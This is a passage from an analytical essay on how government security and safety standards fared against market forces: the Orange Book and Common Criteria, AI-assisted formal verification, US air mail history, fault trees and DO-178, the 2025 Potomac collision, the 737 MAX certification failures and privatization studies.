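IBM could have read the object reuse requirement in the published criteria, but other vendors ran into requirements they had not expected. The criteria applied to "named objects", and companies argued with evaluators for years about what counted as one. A 1988 entry in an online forum for these disputes defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security".

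Evaluators also began to insist on detailed design documents for C2 and B1 products, because they could not judge a system they did not understand. But vendors often hired people to write the documents after the fact, purely for the evaluators, and the developers did not use them. Haddon-Cave found much the same thing in the Nimrod's safety case.

### Systems that few people bought

By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and Honeywell's SCOMP, had reached B2 or above. In 1985 SCOMP became the first product to earn A1.

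MacKenzie and Pottinger interviewed people who had worked on these systems. Honeywell's SCOMP sold fewer than 30 units and never broke even. When Honeywell planned a version for newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would add at most 5 percent to the market for a B3 system. At SCOMP's level of sales, that would have meant one or two extra units. Honeywell dropped the formal proof and aimed for B3.

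Digital Equipment Corporation, then a major computer maker, came close to selling an A1 kernel for its VAX computers. The team worked on a machine inside a locked cage, disconnected from the company's network. The project began in 1981, and outside customers were testing the kernel by late 1989. By then the hardware was slow and expensive compared with Digital's newer models, and the kernel did not support Ethernet, the standard way of connecting office computers. Digital canceled it in 1990. IBM had also built a B2 operating system for personal computers, and gave it to a security company that Walker had founded.

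Lipner, the manager who canceled Digital's kernel, had also reviewed drafts of the Orange Book and later built Microsoft's security process. He therefore has a stake in this history. If the market was too small, his decision was right, and if government evaluation was mostly wasted effort, a company's internal process looks better by comparison. Some people on the VAX project believed there were enough buyers, but Honeywell's own research led it to a conclusion similar to Lipner's, and the National Research Council committee heard much the same from other vendors. Lipner is probably right about demand, but his judgment that the Orange Book did more harm than good rests more on his own opinion.

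### Why the market failed

Weak demand is the best-supported explanation, and the government was a large part of the problem. Of the 30 federal requests for bids from 1989 that the National Academies committee examined, only 13 required bidders to meet published security standards, and five had no security requirements. The Air Force dropped a C2 security requirement for personal computers because no available product met it. A report written after the September 2001 attacks, quoted in eWeek, concluded that agencies had "refused to buy" secure systems "because they were slower and less functional" than ordinary ones.

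Private companies had even less reason to pay. Their security officers spent most of their time on employees who misused their legitimate access, such as a clerk who took money to reduce customers' bills. Rules against reading up and writing down do not prevent this kind of misuse. Banks cared more about someone altering their records than about someone reading them.

Demand rose when the government mandated security controls. A 1987 directive, known as "C2 by '92", required agencies and their contractors to have C2 controls on shared computers with sensitive information by 1992. The center completed 20 evaluations from 1984 through 1990, and 56 in the next eight years. Repeat evaluations of the same products inflate the later number, but most vendors seem to have met the customer's requirement and perhaps exceeded it by one class. Only 15 of the 76 evaluations were at B2 or above.

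Slow evaluation made things worse. By 1990 the center was finishing about five evaluations a year, often with inexperienced staff. "We don't speed things up," one of them told the committee. Sybase, a database company, spent five years developing a product to meet B1 and released it in February 1990, while the center was still reviewing its criteria for databases. The Air Force adopted it anyway for a Military Airlift Command system. But delay can't explain Honeywell's estimate, because Honeywell was estimating how many customers would want a system that already had its A1 rating.

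Export controls were probably not the main obstacle to commercial high-security systems. Companies completed only six B2 evaluations in 15 years, even though the controls applied only to the higher levels, B3 and A1. Lipner called the controls "extremely onerous", but official figures show that the government reviewed about 15 license applications a year and granted every one. Those figures don't include companies that never built a B3 or A1 system because they feared losing foreign sales, which made up half or more of the revenue of many vendors.

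The Orange Book was also a poor fit for networks. It was written for one large computer with many terminals, but companies were buying desktop machines and connecting them. Even in 1996, the C2 rating of Microsoft's Windows NT applied only if the computer had no network connection and its floppy drive was disabled. MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a set of military network devices called Blacker, whose developers often couldn't tell what should count as a subject and what as an object. Blacker received an A1 rating in 1991, after five years of evaluation.

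Finally, the security model was hard to use. The Naval Research Laboratory tried it on military email and found it almost unusable. Under the "no write down" rule, for example, a program that has opened a secret message cannot then send an unclassified reply. Real systems had to exempt some programs, which designers called trusted subjects. The software that manages a shared printer, for instance, has to read top-secret files and also handle unclassified ones. Someone had to prove each exempt program trustworthy, and so the kernels grew, with Digital's containing almost 50,000 statements.

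Few people wanted these products, partly because they fit poorly with networks and their model was awkward. I would list the cost of proof alongside weak demand, because even a small market can be worth serving if the product is cheap enough to make.

### What survived

Nearly every operating system now has most of what class C2 required, including individual logins, records of who did what, and lists of who may open each file. Lipner doubts that the Orange Book deserves the credit and calls it an open question whether vendors would have added these features anyway. The mainframe security products RACF and ACF2 support his doubt, since they grew out of customer demand in the 1970s and early 1980s, before the book existed. The government probably sped up the adoption of these features and made them more uniform.

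Companies kept the security controls their customers could see and use, but mostly dropped the assurance, meaning the small kernels, formal models and design proofs that were supposed to show the controls worked.

Mandatory access control has spread more widely than Lipner's account suggests. He mentions SELinux, an addition to the Linux operating system, as a specialized product with few users. The NSA released SELinux as free software in 2000, and Google has enforced its rules on Android phones since 2014. Android uses it to isolate apps from each other and from the core of the system, which has little to do with clearances, and phone owners never have to think about it. The government practice spread as a free tool once engineers found a use for it that did not inconvenience anyone.

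### The Common Criteria and Microsoft

The Orange Book process was open only to American vendors, so other countries set up their own, and companies had to pay for two evaluations. In 1999 governments agreed on a joint replacement, the Common Criteria. Following a European approach, it mostly separates what a product does from how strong the evidence is, so a simple product can earn a high level of assurance. By 2015, 17 countries were running evaluations and nine more accepted the results.

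The early evaluations relied heavily on design documents. In the late 1990s, independent researchers began to publish flaws in commercial software, and evaluated products proved no harder to attack than others. Windows 2000 received a Common Criteria certificate in October 2002, and the Blaster worm spread through it in August 2003. In 2014, the American scheme announced that broad evaluations of operating systems were not worth their cost, and limited itself to testing specific features.

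Microsoft had meanwhile changed how it wrote software. In January 2002, after worms had spread through its server products, Bill Gates told employees to put security ahead of new features. The company stopped work on Windows for about two months while developers took security training and searched their code for flaws. This work grew into the Security Development Lifecycle, which Microsoft made mandatory for most of its products in 2004. Developers list the likely attacks on a design, run automatic checks on the code and test the program with malformed inputs. A security team reviews the product before release. Lipner created the process and led it for many years.

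Like the military standards, Microsoft's process emphasizes design, but it works very differently. It applies to every release and concentrates on mistakes that attackers actually exploit. Microsoft adopted it mainly because of angry customers and bad publicity, not because a law or government contract required it. That is a better result than we would expect from a company with so little competition, given Shleifer's argument about reputation. The reviewers are separate from the product teams, much like NASA's technical authority, but they work for Microsoft, and outsiders see only what the company chooses to publish.

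These security habits did not last on their own. In 2023 Chinese hackers broke into Microsoft's email service and read the messages of senior American officials. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel that investigated major intrusions, concluded in 2024 that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul. Microsoft responded by linking part of its top executives' pay to security. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board.

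### Security rules for software makers now

The United States still relies mainly on its power as a customer. After hackers used a SolarWinds software update to enter federal networks in 2020, the government began requiring its suppliers to sign a statement that they followed secure development practices. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the common requirement and left each agency to decide what to ask for, which looks a lot like the uneven purchasing of 1989.

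The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets legal security requirements for most software and connected devices sold there, whoever the customer is. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. From December 2027, they will also have to design products securely and supply security updates. Most manufacturers can assess their own compliance, so the act may produce a lot of paperwork that does little to improve security, as the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft did little to improve safety. A separate directive, which applies to products sold from December 9, 2026, makes software companies liable to consumers for certain kinds of harm from defective products, even if the companies weren't negligent. Until now, license terms have protected them from most of that cost.

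### Cheaper proof

In the early 1980s a trained specialist could verify two to six lines of code a day, and fewer than 200 people had the skill. At that rate, verifying the code in Digital's kernel would have taken one person 33 to 100 years. Verification remained slow for a long time. Researchers later spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, a small kernel with 8,700 lines of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). That is fewer than two lines per person per day, although the seL4 proof covered much more than most earlier ones.

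AI has now greatly reduced the work needed to write computer-checked proofs. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how its model Claude, working largely on its own, wrote 13 million lines of proof in 11 days. Mathematicians had been working on a similar project since 2024.

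A month later, Anthropic and a partner, Theorem, applied the same ability to ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are shared code that other programs rely on. The team started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes, and turned each one into a mathematical statement that the compiled program does not crash on any input under 64 megabytes. Claude wrote the proofs, and a small, separate program checked every step. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that the work took a few weeks. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that years of fuzz testing had missed, according to OpenNET (2026).

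These proofs go further than A1 because they cover the machine code that runs, but they are narrower in other ways. A program proven never to crash can still show a secret to the wrong person, and the proofs apply only to single-threaded programs on a mathematical model of one type of chip, RISC-V. Other groups are filling in some of the gaps. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof, made with AI models and expert guidance, that covers a complete program on the x86 chips found in most PCs and servers. Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains seL4's proofs, finished proving in August that the kernel stops one application from learning another's information without permission on AArch64, the type of chip in most phones. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped pay for that work, which is close to what the Anderson panel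 wanted in 1972.

Cheap, fast proofs remove the part of the old market failure that came from cost and delay. Honeywell gave up A1 because the revenue from 5 percent more customers would not cover the cost of the specialists, but those customers are worth having if the proof takes a few weeks of computer time. A machine can check a proof far faster than the center's staff could read design documents. Neumann's objection about new versions is also much weaker, since an AI model can redo the proof when the code changes.

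*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that the bottleneck has moved to deciding what to prove, which means writing the specification and choosing the assumptions. Their company sells verification, so they have an interest in this claim, but the Navy's email experiment supports it, because even a perfect proof that the system obeyed Bell and LaPadula's rules would not have made it easier to use.

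Demand is also uncertain. AI companies, security firms and a British government agency are behind most of these proofs, and there is little sign yet of ordinary software buyers asking for them. The European rules do not require formal proof either. A vendor that skips it will lose few sales until a large customer refuses to buy without it, and even the Defense Department did not do so consistently in the 1980s.

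## Aviation: what passed between military and civil flying

Aircraft makers cannot sell an airliner until a regulator has approved it, so they have less freedom than the software companies that ignored the Orange Book's higher classes. Military and civil aviation have also developed together, and methods have passed in both directions. Between 1918 and 1934, even the job of flying the US mail passed from the Army to the Post Office, then to private contractors, back to the Army, and finally back to private airlines.

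### The air mail, 1918–1934

The Army flew the first mail in May 1918, and the Post Office took over with civilian pilots that August. Most of its aircraft were war-surplus DH-4 biplanes with no radios or instruments. Air & Space Magazine's *Crash Course* describes their lethal stalls and frail landing gear, and quotes a pilot who called them "a deadly liability". Post Office managers added to the danger by firing two pilots for refusing to fly in fog, and the pilots went on strike over the firings in July 1919.

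The Post Office Department hired about 200 pilots, according to USPS's *List of Airmail Pilots Employed by the Post Office Department*. USPS (2016) counts 32 who died carrying the mail, and Atlas Obscura's *The Pilots Who Risked Their Lives to Deliver the Mail* counts 35, which is about one in six by either count.

Most of those deaths came early, and the service became much safer while the Post Office still ran it. In 1919 one pilot died for roughly every 115,000 miles flown. In *The memoirs of Will H. Hays* (1955), the former postmaster general recalled that by mid-1922 the department could report a single death in its last million miles. The department had dropped most of its side routes to concentrate on the transcontinental one and modified its aircraft as pilots found faults. It later added beacons and lighted emergency fields for night flying.

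In 1925 Congress decided to turn the mail over to private contractors, who were carrying all of it by September 1927. The contractors inherited pilots, routes and lighted airways that the state had paid for. At first the government paid them by weight, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Air Mail Fiasco* (2008) describes one carrier shipping a cast iron stove as air mail to collect the subsidy. Under a 1930 law, the government paid for cargo space instead and the postmaster general could pass over low bidders, which favored large airlines with bigger aircraft. TIME reported that United lost two pilots in five years and 15 million miles on its Chicago–Oakland route.

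President Roosevelt canceled the airmail contracts in February 1934, after a Senate investigation alleged collusion, and gave the Army ten days to take over. The Army flew the mail until June 1. Sources put the number of crashes at either 57 (Air Force Historical Foundation, *June 1, 1934*) or 66, but agree on 12 deaths in 1.5 million miles.

| Operator | Deaths counted | Miles per death |
|---|---|---|
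| Post Office, 1919 | Pilots | About 115,000 |
| Post Office, around 1922 | One | About 1 million |
| United, Chicago–Oakland, first five years | 2 pilots | 7.5 million |
| Army, February–June 1934 | 12 people | 125,000 |
| All airlines, 1934 | 10 pilots and 21 passengers | About 1.6 million |

The last figure is an estimate based on official statistics published in TIME, which show 73 airline accidents in 1934 and nearly 700,000 miles flown per accident. By this measure the Army was about as dangerous as the Post Office had been in 1919, and about 13 times as dangerous as the airlines. The true gap was probably smaller. Three of the Army's dead were on training flights and one was a passenger on a ferry flight, and the mileage may not include those trips. Without these four deaths, the Army was about nine times as dangerous as the airlines. The Army also flew mostly in late winter and spring,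 while the airline figures cover the whole year.

Weather explains some of the rest, as two blizzards struck in the operation's first weeks. The airlines, which were still flying passengers that winter, also had crashes. A United aircraft went down near Salt Lake City on February 23, killing eight people, and an American Airlines crash killed four around March 9, the day four Army airmen died.

Army and airline crews differed far more in training and equipment than in the weather they faced. Only 31 of the Army's 250 or so mail pilots had more than 50 hours of night flying, although most mail traveled at night. Airline crews had modern aircraft with radios and instruments, while the Army used 14 types of aircraft, mainly open-cockpit biplanes. Army mechanics who had never worked with flight instruments sometimes installed compasses where the pilots couldn't see them.

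The Army improved as well. On March 10, after a furious meeting with Roosevelt, General Benjamin Foulois, the head of the Air Corps, suspended the flights. He removed pilots with less than two years' experience and restarted with eight routes instead of 17. There were two more deaths that month and none in April or May. The weather also improved that spring, so the records can't show how much of the drop in deaths came from using better pilots.

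The airlines' advantage in 1934 came mostly from pilots who had flown the same routes at night for years, and who still worked for the airlines after Roosevelt took back the contracts. The Army's leaders also hid their own pilots' inexperience. Foulois told a House committee that his men had "a great deal of experience" of flying at night and in fog. Army flying was not unusually dangerous that year by the Army's own standards. The Army lost 54 people in flying accidents in 1934, including the 12 killed in the mail operation, compared with 46 in 1933 and 47 in 1935.

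### Fault trees: from Minuteman to airliners

A fault tree is a diagram that begins with one disaster and traces the combinations of failures that could cause it. Ericson (1999) credits the technique to H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell Labs, who developed it for the Air Force around 1961 to evaluate the launch controls of the Minuteman nuclear missile. Boeing also worked on Minuteman. One of its engineers, Dave Haasl, recognized the method's value in 1963, and the next year the company began using it to analyze the entire missile system. By about 1966 Boeing was using it on commercial aircraft.

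Safety methods passed between military and civil flying mainly through one company, Boeing, which worked for both kinds of customer. *Fault Tree for Safety*, a booklet written for Boeing's designers, explains that engineers adapted fault tree analysis to aircraft and used it on the supersonic transport and other civil projects. They took their failure rates from Air Force and Navy maintenance records and from airlines around the world.

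Most of a tree consists of two kinds of junction, called gates. Under an OR gate, any one of several events is enough to cause the next, so the probabilities of rare events roughly add. Under an AND gate, all the events must happen, so their probabilities multiply if they are independent.

The booklet's example is a theoretical airliner that loses its steering during the takeoff run. One path to that event starts with a loose part that blocks the linkage behind the rudder pedals. Boeing's figures for this path are:

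- A loose part blocks the linkage once in 1,000 flight hours, or 0.001 per hour.
- The aircraft spends 45 seconds on the takeoff run in every five hours of flying, or 0.0025 of the time.
- It is moving too slowly for the rudder to steer it with a probability of 0.6.
- The pilot fails to keep it straight one time in 100, or 0.01.

Multiplying these gives the rate for the whole path:

0.001 × 0.0025 × 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.000000015 per flight hour

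Boeing used a computer simulation to estimate how often steering would be lost, because a fault tree with 200 gates can have millions of paths. For one path, the simulation matched the earlier result of 1.5 losses per 100 million hours. The total for all paths was about 12. The engineers then tried five design changes, such as a cover to keep loose parts out of the linkage, and the total fell to 4.3.

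The tree shows which repairs are worth making, but it contains only the events someone thought of, so it would not have prevented the loss of SpaceShipTwo. The pilot's failure rate matters as much as any part's. If pilots fail one time in 10 instead of one in 100, this path becomes ten times as likely. Boeing acknowledged in its booklet that finding numbers for human performance had been "slow and sometimes painful".

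In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers list the ways each component can fail and trace how each failure would affect the whole system. The US military published a procedure for this in 1949, and SAE, an engineering society, issued one for the aerospace industry in 1967. The method no longer depended on the military by 1998, when the Defense Department canceled its own standard and told users to consult other published documents.

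### DO-178 and the rules for software

Civil regulators gave companies a strong reason to keep using these methods. In 1970 the FAA began requiring airliner makers to show that any failure that could destroy the aircraft was "extremely improbable", which its later guidance defined as about one in a billion flight hours. The FAA allows less severe failures to happen more often.

Nobody can measure the failure rate of software that precisely, because software doesn't wear out and a fault may stay hidden until an unusual input arrives. DO-178 instead sets standards for how developers write and check the code. RTCA, a nonprofit group in which manufacturers, airlines and government agencies agree on technical standards, first published it in 1982. The current version, DO-178C, dates from 2011.

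| Worst effect of a failure | Acceptable chance per flight hour | Software level | Objectives to meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: likely loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous: a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major: much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
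| None | No limit | E | 0 |

At Level A, developers must trace the code to written requirements and show by testing that every condition in every decision can change that decision's outcome on its own. Someone other than the author must do much of the checking.

This is demanding and expensive, like the Orange Book's higher classes, but airliner makers accepted it. They had helped write the standard, and following it was the usual way to get the FAA's approval. They couldn't sell airliners without that approval, whereas Honeywell could drop its A1 rating and lose only a sale or two. Military programs later borrowed DO-178. Lockheed, for example, used it in the 1990s for software on the C-130J, a military transport it also wanted to certify for civil use.

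Under DO-178, engineers must show that software meets its requirements, and the more dangerous they think a failure would be, the more evidence they must provide. If they underrate the danger, the standard requires less evidence. This weakness is important in the case of the 737 MAX.

### NASA's part in reporting and crew training

In December 1974 a TWA crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport misunderstood a clearance, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United crew had nearly done the same. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. The FAA started a national reporting program in 1975, but many pilots distrusted it, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. This became the Aviation Safety Reporting System, the confidential system for pilots that Reason described.

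NASA also helped airlines with crew resource management, which trains captains to use the knowledge of everyone in the cockpit and trains junior crew members to speak up. In December 1978 a United DC-8 ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain was dealing with a landing gear problem, and ten people died. The other crew members had mentioned the fuel, but not forcefully enough. NASA researchers had been studying similar cases and held a workshop for airlines in 1979. United began its training program in 1981. In 1986 NASA held another workshop with the Air Force's Military Airlift Command, and the armed services developed their own versions of the training.

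The FAA did not make the training compulsory for major airlines until the 1990s, so legal pressure can't explain why United adopted it so early. The training cost little compared with redesigning an aircraft, and pilots had an obvious personal interest in it. This is one of the better examples of private firms adopting a state agency's practice because they believed in it.

### What the military took from the airlines

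By the 1990s the airlines were ahead of the military in using data from ordinary flights. In flight-data monitoring, software searches the recordings from routine flights for warning signs, such as an approach that was too fast. European airlines did this first, and the FAA began a trial with American airlines in 1995. Airlines combined the monitoring with protected reports from pilots and with trained observers who ride in the cockpit. From 2015, the FAA required airlines to combine these programs in a safety management system.

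The armed services adopted these practices later and less completely. According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a 2017 Defense Department instruction required them to set up all three programs but allowed a service to skip flight-data monitoring if a study found that it wasn't cost-effective. An Army official testified that the monitoring was an "unfunded requirement" and that the Army had asked the Office of the Secretary of Defense for resources but had not received them. The Army did not order a formal safety management system until August 2024, and its units have until the end of 2030 to comply fully.

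Congress had already asked for an outside opinion from the National Commission on Military Aviation Safety. The commission's *Report to the President and the Congress of the United States* (2020) counted more than 6,000 noncombat mishaps from 2013 through 2018, which killed 198 people and destroyed 157 aircraft. The commission thought only some airline practices would suit the military. But it found that the Defense Department, unlike the commercial sector, was not properly organized to analyze safety data, set common standards or check what the services were doing. It proposed a Joint Safety Council, which Congress created in 2021.

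The commission also found a lot of production pressure in the military, even though it has no private owner. Pilots were flying too little and doing too many other jobs, and one junior officer complained that an instructor pilot was trying to get a forklift license. A Marine unit that had lost its funding reused $5 disposable filters on its aircraft. The commission blamed much of this on Congress, which had failed to pass a defense budget on time in 13 of the previous 18 years, but the commission conceded that there was little empirical research on the effects of late budgets.

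### Why military and airline accident rates don't compare

Comparing these losses with the airlines' record does not show that private operators are safer, mainly because military and airline crews do different work. Military crews practice flying low, in formation and in the dark, often into places without a runway. An airliner spends most of its time cruising between airports, which adds many safe hours to its total. The AH-64 attack helicopter, which has no airline equivalent, was involved in nine of the Army's most serious accidents in fiscal 2024.

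Military and civil definitions of an accident also differ. The Army puts an accident in its most serious category, Class A, if it kills or permanently disables someone or does more than $2.5 million in damage. A hard landing can therefore count even if no one is hurt, and rising repair costs can raise the rate without any change in safety. Civil investigators define an accident by death, serious injury or substantial damage, regardless of repair costs. Airline accident rates are also often per departure instead of per flight hour.

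It is fairer to compare the Army with its own past record. It had 15 Class A flight accidents in fiscal 2024, or 1.90 per 100,000 flight hours, its highest rate since 2007. Between 2013 and 2023, its aviators' average flight experience fell by 300 hours. This decline may not have caused the accidents, but pilot inexperience is the same weakness that Foulois concealed in 1934.

### The collision near Washington

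On the night of January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter on a training flight struck a PSA Airlines jet about to land at Reagan National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The helicopter was following a published route along the Potomac River that passed below the approach to one of the runways. Even at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet, a helicopter near the riverbank would have been only about 75 feet below a landing aircraft. The Black Hawk was flying above 200 feet, and the Army had not made sure its pilots knew how far off their altimeters could be.

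The brigade that flew the helicopter had none of the three programs in the 2017 instruction. It could learn that its helicopters regularly exceeded the route altitudes only if a crew or the FAA reported it, and no pilot the NTSB interviewed had ever filed a near-miss report. In the year before the collision, the brigade's safety manager received five near-miss reports from the battalion, but three concerned wildlife and one an off-duty event. The battalion's safety officer spent about three-quarters of his time on workplace safety, and his latest briefing to aircrews covered slips and falls in winter. Yet an inspection in November 2024 had rated the battalion's safety management 94 percent compliant, which looks much like the paper safety in the Nimrod case.

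The FAA had far more information and did little with it. After an airliner and a military helicopter nearly collided in the same area in 2013, local controllers proposed moving or removing the route, but managers above them did neither. The managers also refused to mark danger spots on the helicopter chart, saying that "hotspots" were for ground traffic. Investigators found no evidence that the agency had carried out its own required annual reviews of the route. Between June 2022 and May 2025, an automated system produced 874 reports of possible risk around the airport, and FAA reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision.

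The FAA had a well-documented safety management system at the time. The control tower's manager told investigators that the tower's safety culture was "robust". A former quality control specialist there said that management discouraged reports because they made the tower look bad, and that she had faced retaliation for raising concerns.

PSA had the commercial practices that the Army lacked, including a safety management system approved in 2015, but it also missed the danger. It could see its own pilots' reports and flight data, but not the radar data that showed how often helicopters came close. Investigators asked four PSA pilots about the helicopter routes, and only one, who used to fly in the area for the military, knew the details. The Army would have learned something about its own altitude problem by monitoring its flights. But the conflict with landing aircraft became clear only when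 someone combined several organizations' data, and no one was responsible for doing that.

The NTSB listed the FAA's choice of route first among the causes and the Army's incomplete safety management system as a contributing factor. So the most serious failures in this accident were at two government agencies. However, the FAA was also managing airport traffic that reflected what airlines wanted to schedule, and controllers had come to treat "make it work" as routine. In December 2025 the FAA announced it would replace its separate internal safety management systems with a single one.

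### The 737 MAX and delegated certification

Boeing had used fault trees for half a century when it designed the 737 MAX, and it routinely worked with the DO-178 software standard and an experienced regulator. Two of these aircraft still crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of an airliner itself. It used to appoint individual company engineers, who reported to the agency, to approve much of the work. Since 2009, Boeing has selected and managed these engineers itself, and the FAA has supervised the organization as a whole. A good argument for delegation is that the people who know a design best usually work for the firm that created it. But the FAA still has to know enough to choose which questions to keep for itself. On the 737 MAX, it delegated most of the work,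 including much of the review of the flight controls.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted farther forward, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS that moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. In the original design, MCAS worked only at high speed, required two kinds of signal and moved the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds. MCAS could then move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees, repeatedly, and relied on one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

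Boeing had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major" and kept that rating. A rating of "catastrophic" would have ruled out dependence on a single sensor. In giving the lower rating, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and begin to correct it within about three seconds. It tested this in a simulator by moving the tail, but did not simulate the sensor failure that would cause the movement and also set off several other alarms. A House committee later discovered that in 2012 one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond and had found the result catastrophic.

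In both crashes, a faulty signal from one sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly. The code met its requirements, so stricter checking under DO-178 would probably not have prevented the crashes. The mistake was in the assumption about pilots, which had the same role as the 1-in-100 figure in Boeing's old example.

Some of the evidence fits Hart and colleagues' contractor, who knowingly saves money in a way that harms someone else. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training. In 2021 the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that set the training requirements. It is less clear that anyone deliberately underrated the hazard. Key FAA engineers did not know how much MCAS had changed, so the FAA lacked the knowledge to object, as the overseer did in the case of Starliner's missing fault tolerance.

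The FAA's behavior after the first crash is harder to excuse. Its analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but the agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The FAA showed some dependence on industry, some slowness to act on credible warnings and some lack of technical competence. The National Academies list all three among the weaknesses that matter in a regulator when they discuss Japan's nuclear regulator before the Fukushima disaster.

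The MAX returned to service in the United States in late 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and acts only once for each event, and pilots must train for it in a simulator. A law passed that December gave the FAA more control over the company employees who act on its behalf.

### Boeing's culture after the crashes

The FAA's expert panel reported in February 2024 that the problem went beyond one piece of software. Boeing's human factors specialists, who study how pilots use an aircraft, had set the industry standard with their work on the 757 and 767. They had since lost influence because Boeing reorganized, cut and dispersed staff, and moved its headquarters. These specialists were the people most likely to have questioned the three-second assumption.

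The panel also reported that Boeing, whose safety motto was "Seek, Speak & Listen", paid little attention to seeking or listening and asked the visiting experts very few questions during the review. Employees thought the new safety management system should run alongside the old safety boards without disturbing them. The panel praised a program in which staff taught the system's principles to their colleagues, which is close to what Schein would have recommended.

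In its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024), the FAA accepts all 53 of the panel's recommendations, including seven addressed to the agency alone. The panel gave Boeing six months to produce a plan. The FAA's administrator cut that to 90 days, according to a statement published by the Senate Commerce Committee.

Many people trace Boeing's troubles to its 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas, a competitor that by then worked mostly for the military. In this account, McDonnell Douglas executives took over the combined company and put costs and the share price ahead of engineering. Harry Stonecipher, who came from McDonnell Douglas and later ran Boeing, said in 2004 that he had meant to change the culture so that Boeing ran more like a business. In 2001 Boeing moved its headquarters from Seattle to Chicago, far from most of the engineers who designed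 its airliners, and the panel listed that move as one cause of the decline in human factors.

The timing only partly supports blaming the McDonnell Douglas merger for the change in Boeing's safety culture. A flaw in the 737's rudder controls caused fatal crashes in 1991 and 1994, before the merger, and the 777s and 737s that Boeing built in the two decades after it have very good safety records. Competition from Airbus, pressure from investors and harder bargaining by airlines after deregulation would also have pushed Boeing to cut costs even without the merger, and there is no comparable company that could show how Boeing would have changed without it. The merger probably contributed, but the evidence is mainly former employees' accounts and the order of events. Even if the merger was to blame, the example doesn't clearly support either side of an argument about commercialization, because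 McDonnell Douglas sold mostly to the state.

Boeing's problems continued after the MAX returned to service. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight because factory workers had not replaced the four bolts that held it. Nobody died. The FAA limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month and raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. In 2019 the agency had stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new MAX. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing some of them, with the company and the agency alternating weeks, and Boeing still had only part of this authority at the start of 2026. The rule requiring manufacturers to have a safety management system took effect in May 2024, but existing manufacturers have until May 2027 to fully implement one.

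## Statistical studies of privatization, deregulation and public ownership

To find out whether private owners have more accidents than public ones, researchers have to follow many organizations through a change of owner, or compare public and private bodies that do the same work. Investigators' reports on the 737 MAX and the collision near Washington can't show this, because investigators study failures.

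Few statistical studies have measured how privatization affects health and safety. Evans (2013), in *The economics of railway safety*, describes a review that searched for studies of this effect in any industry in developed countries since 1945. The search began with more than 13,000 titles and ended with 11 usable studies. The review found no robust evidence that privatization had raised injury rates among workers or customers, though the best study found more stress-related illness after a privatization that cut jobs. It concluded that much of the public debate had taken place "in an empirical void".

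### How difference-in-differences works

Safety in most mature industries improves over time whoever the owner is, so a plant will often be safer after a sale than before it. Difference-in-differences studies account for this by taking the change in safety at organizations that got a new owner and subtracting the change over the same years at similar organizations that didn't. The figures in this example are invented and show unplanned shutdowns per reactor per year.

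| | Before the sales | After the sales | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors that changed owner | 2.0 | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| Reactors that did not | 1.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |

Shutdowns per reactor per year fell by 0.8 at the sold reactors and by 0.5 at the unsold ones. The difference-in-differences estimate is therefore −0.8 − (−0.5) = −0.3, so the sales prevented about 0.3 shutdowns per reactor per year. Looking only at the sold reactors would credit the sales with the whole fall of 0.8, while looking only at the later years would suggest that the new owners were worse, because the sold reactors had 1.2 shutdowns per year and the unsold ones had 1.0.

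The method assumes that without the sales both groups would have changed by the same amount. Researchers can check whether the groups moved in parallel before the sales, but not whether they would have continued to. The result also depends on whether change is measured as a number of shutdowns or as a percentage. The unsold reactors cut their shutdowns by a third. If the sold reactors would have done the same without a sale, they would have reached 1.33, and the estimated benefit shrinks from 0.3 to 0.13. This is a serious problem whenever the organizations that change hands were worse to begin with.

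### American nuclear plants

Starting in the late 1990s, many US states deregulated their electricity markets, and utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent power producers. A regulated utility charges prices that officials set to cover its costs, much like a contractor on cost-plus terms. An independent producer sells at the market price and keeps any money it saves. Some policymakers worried that the new owners would neglect safety.

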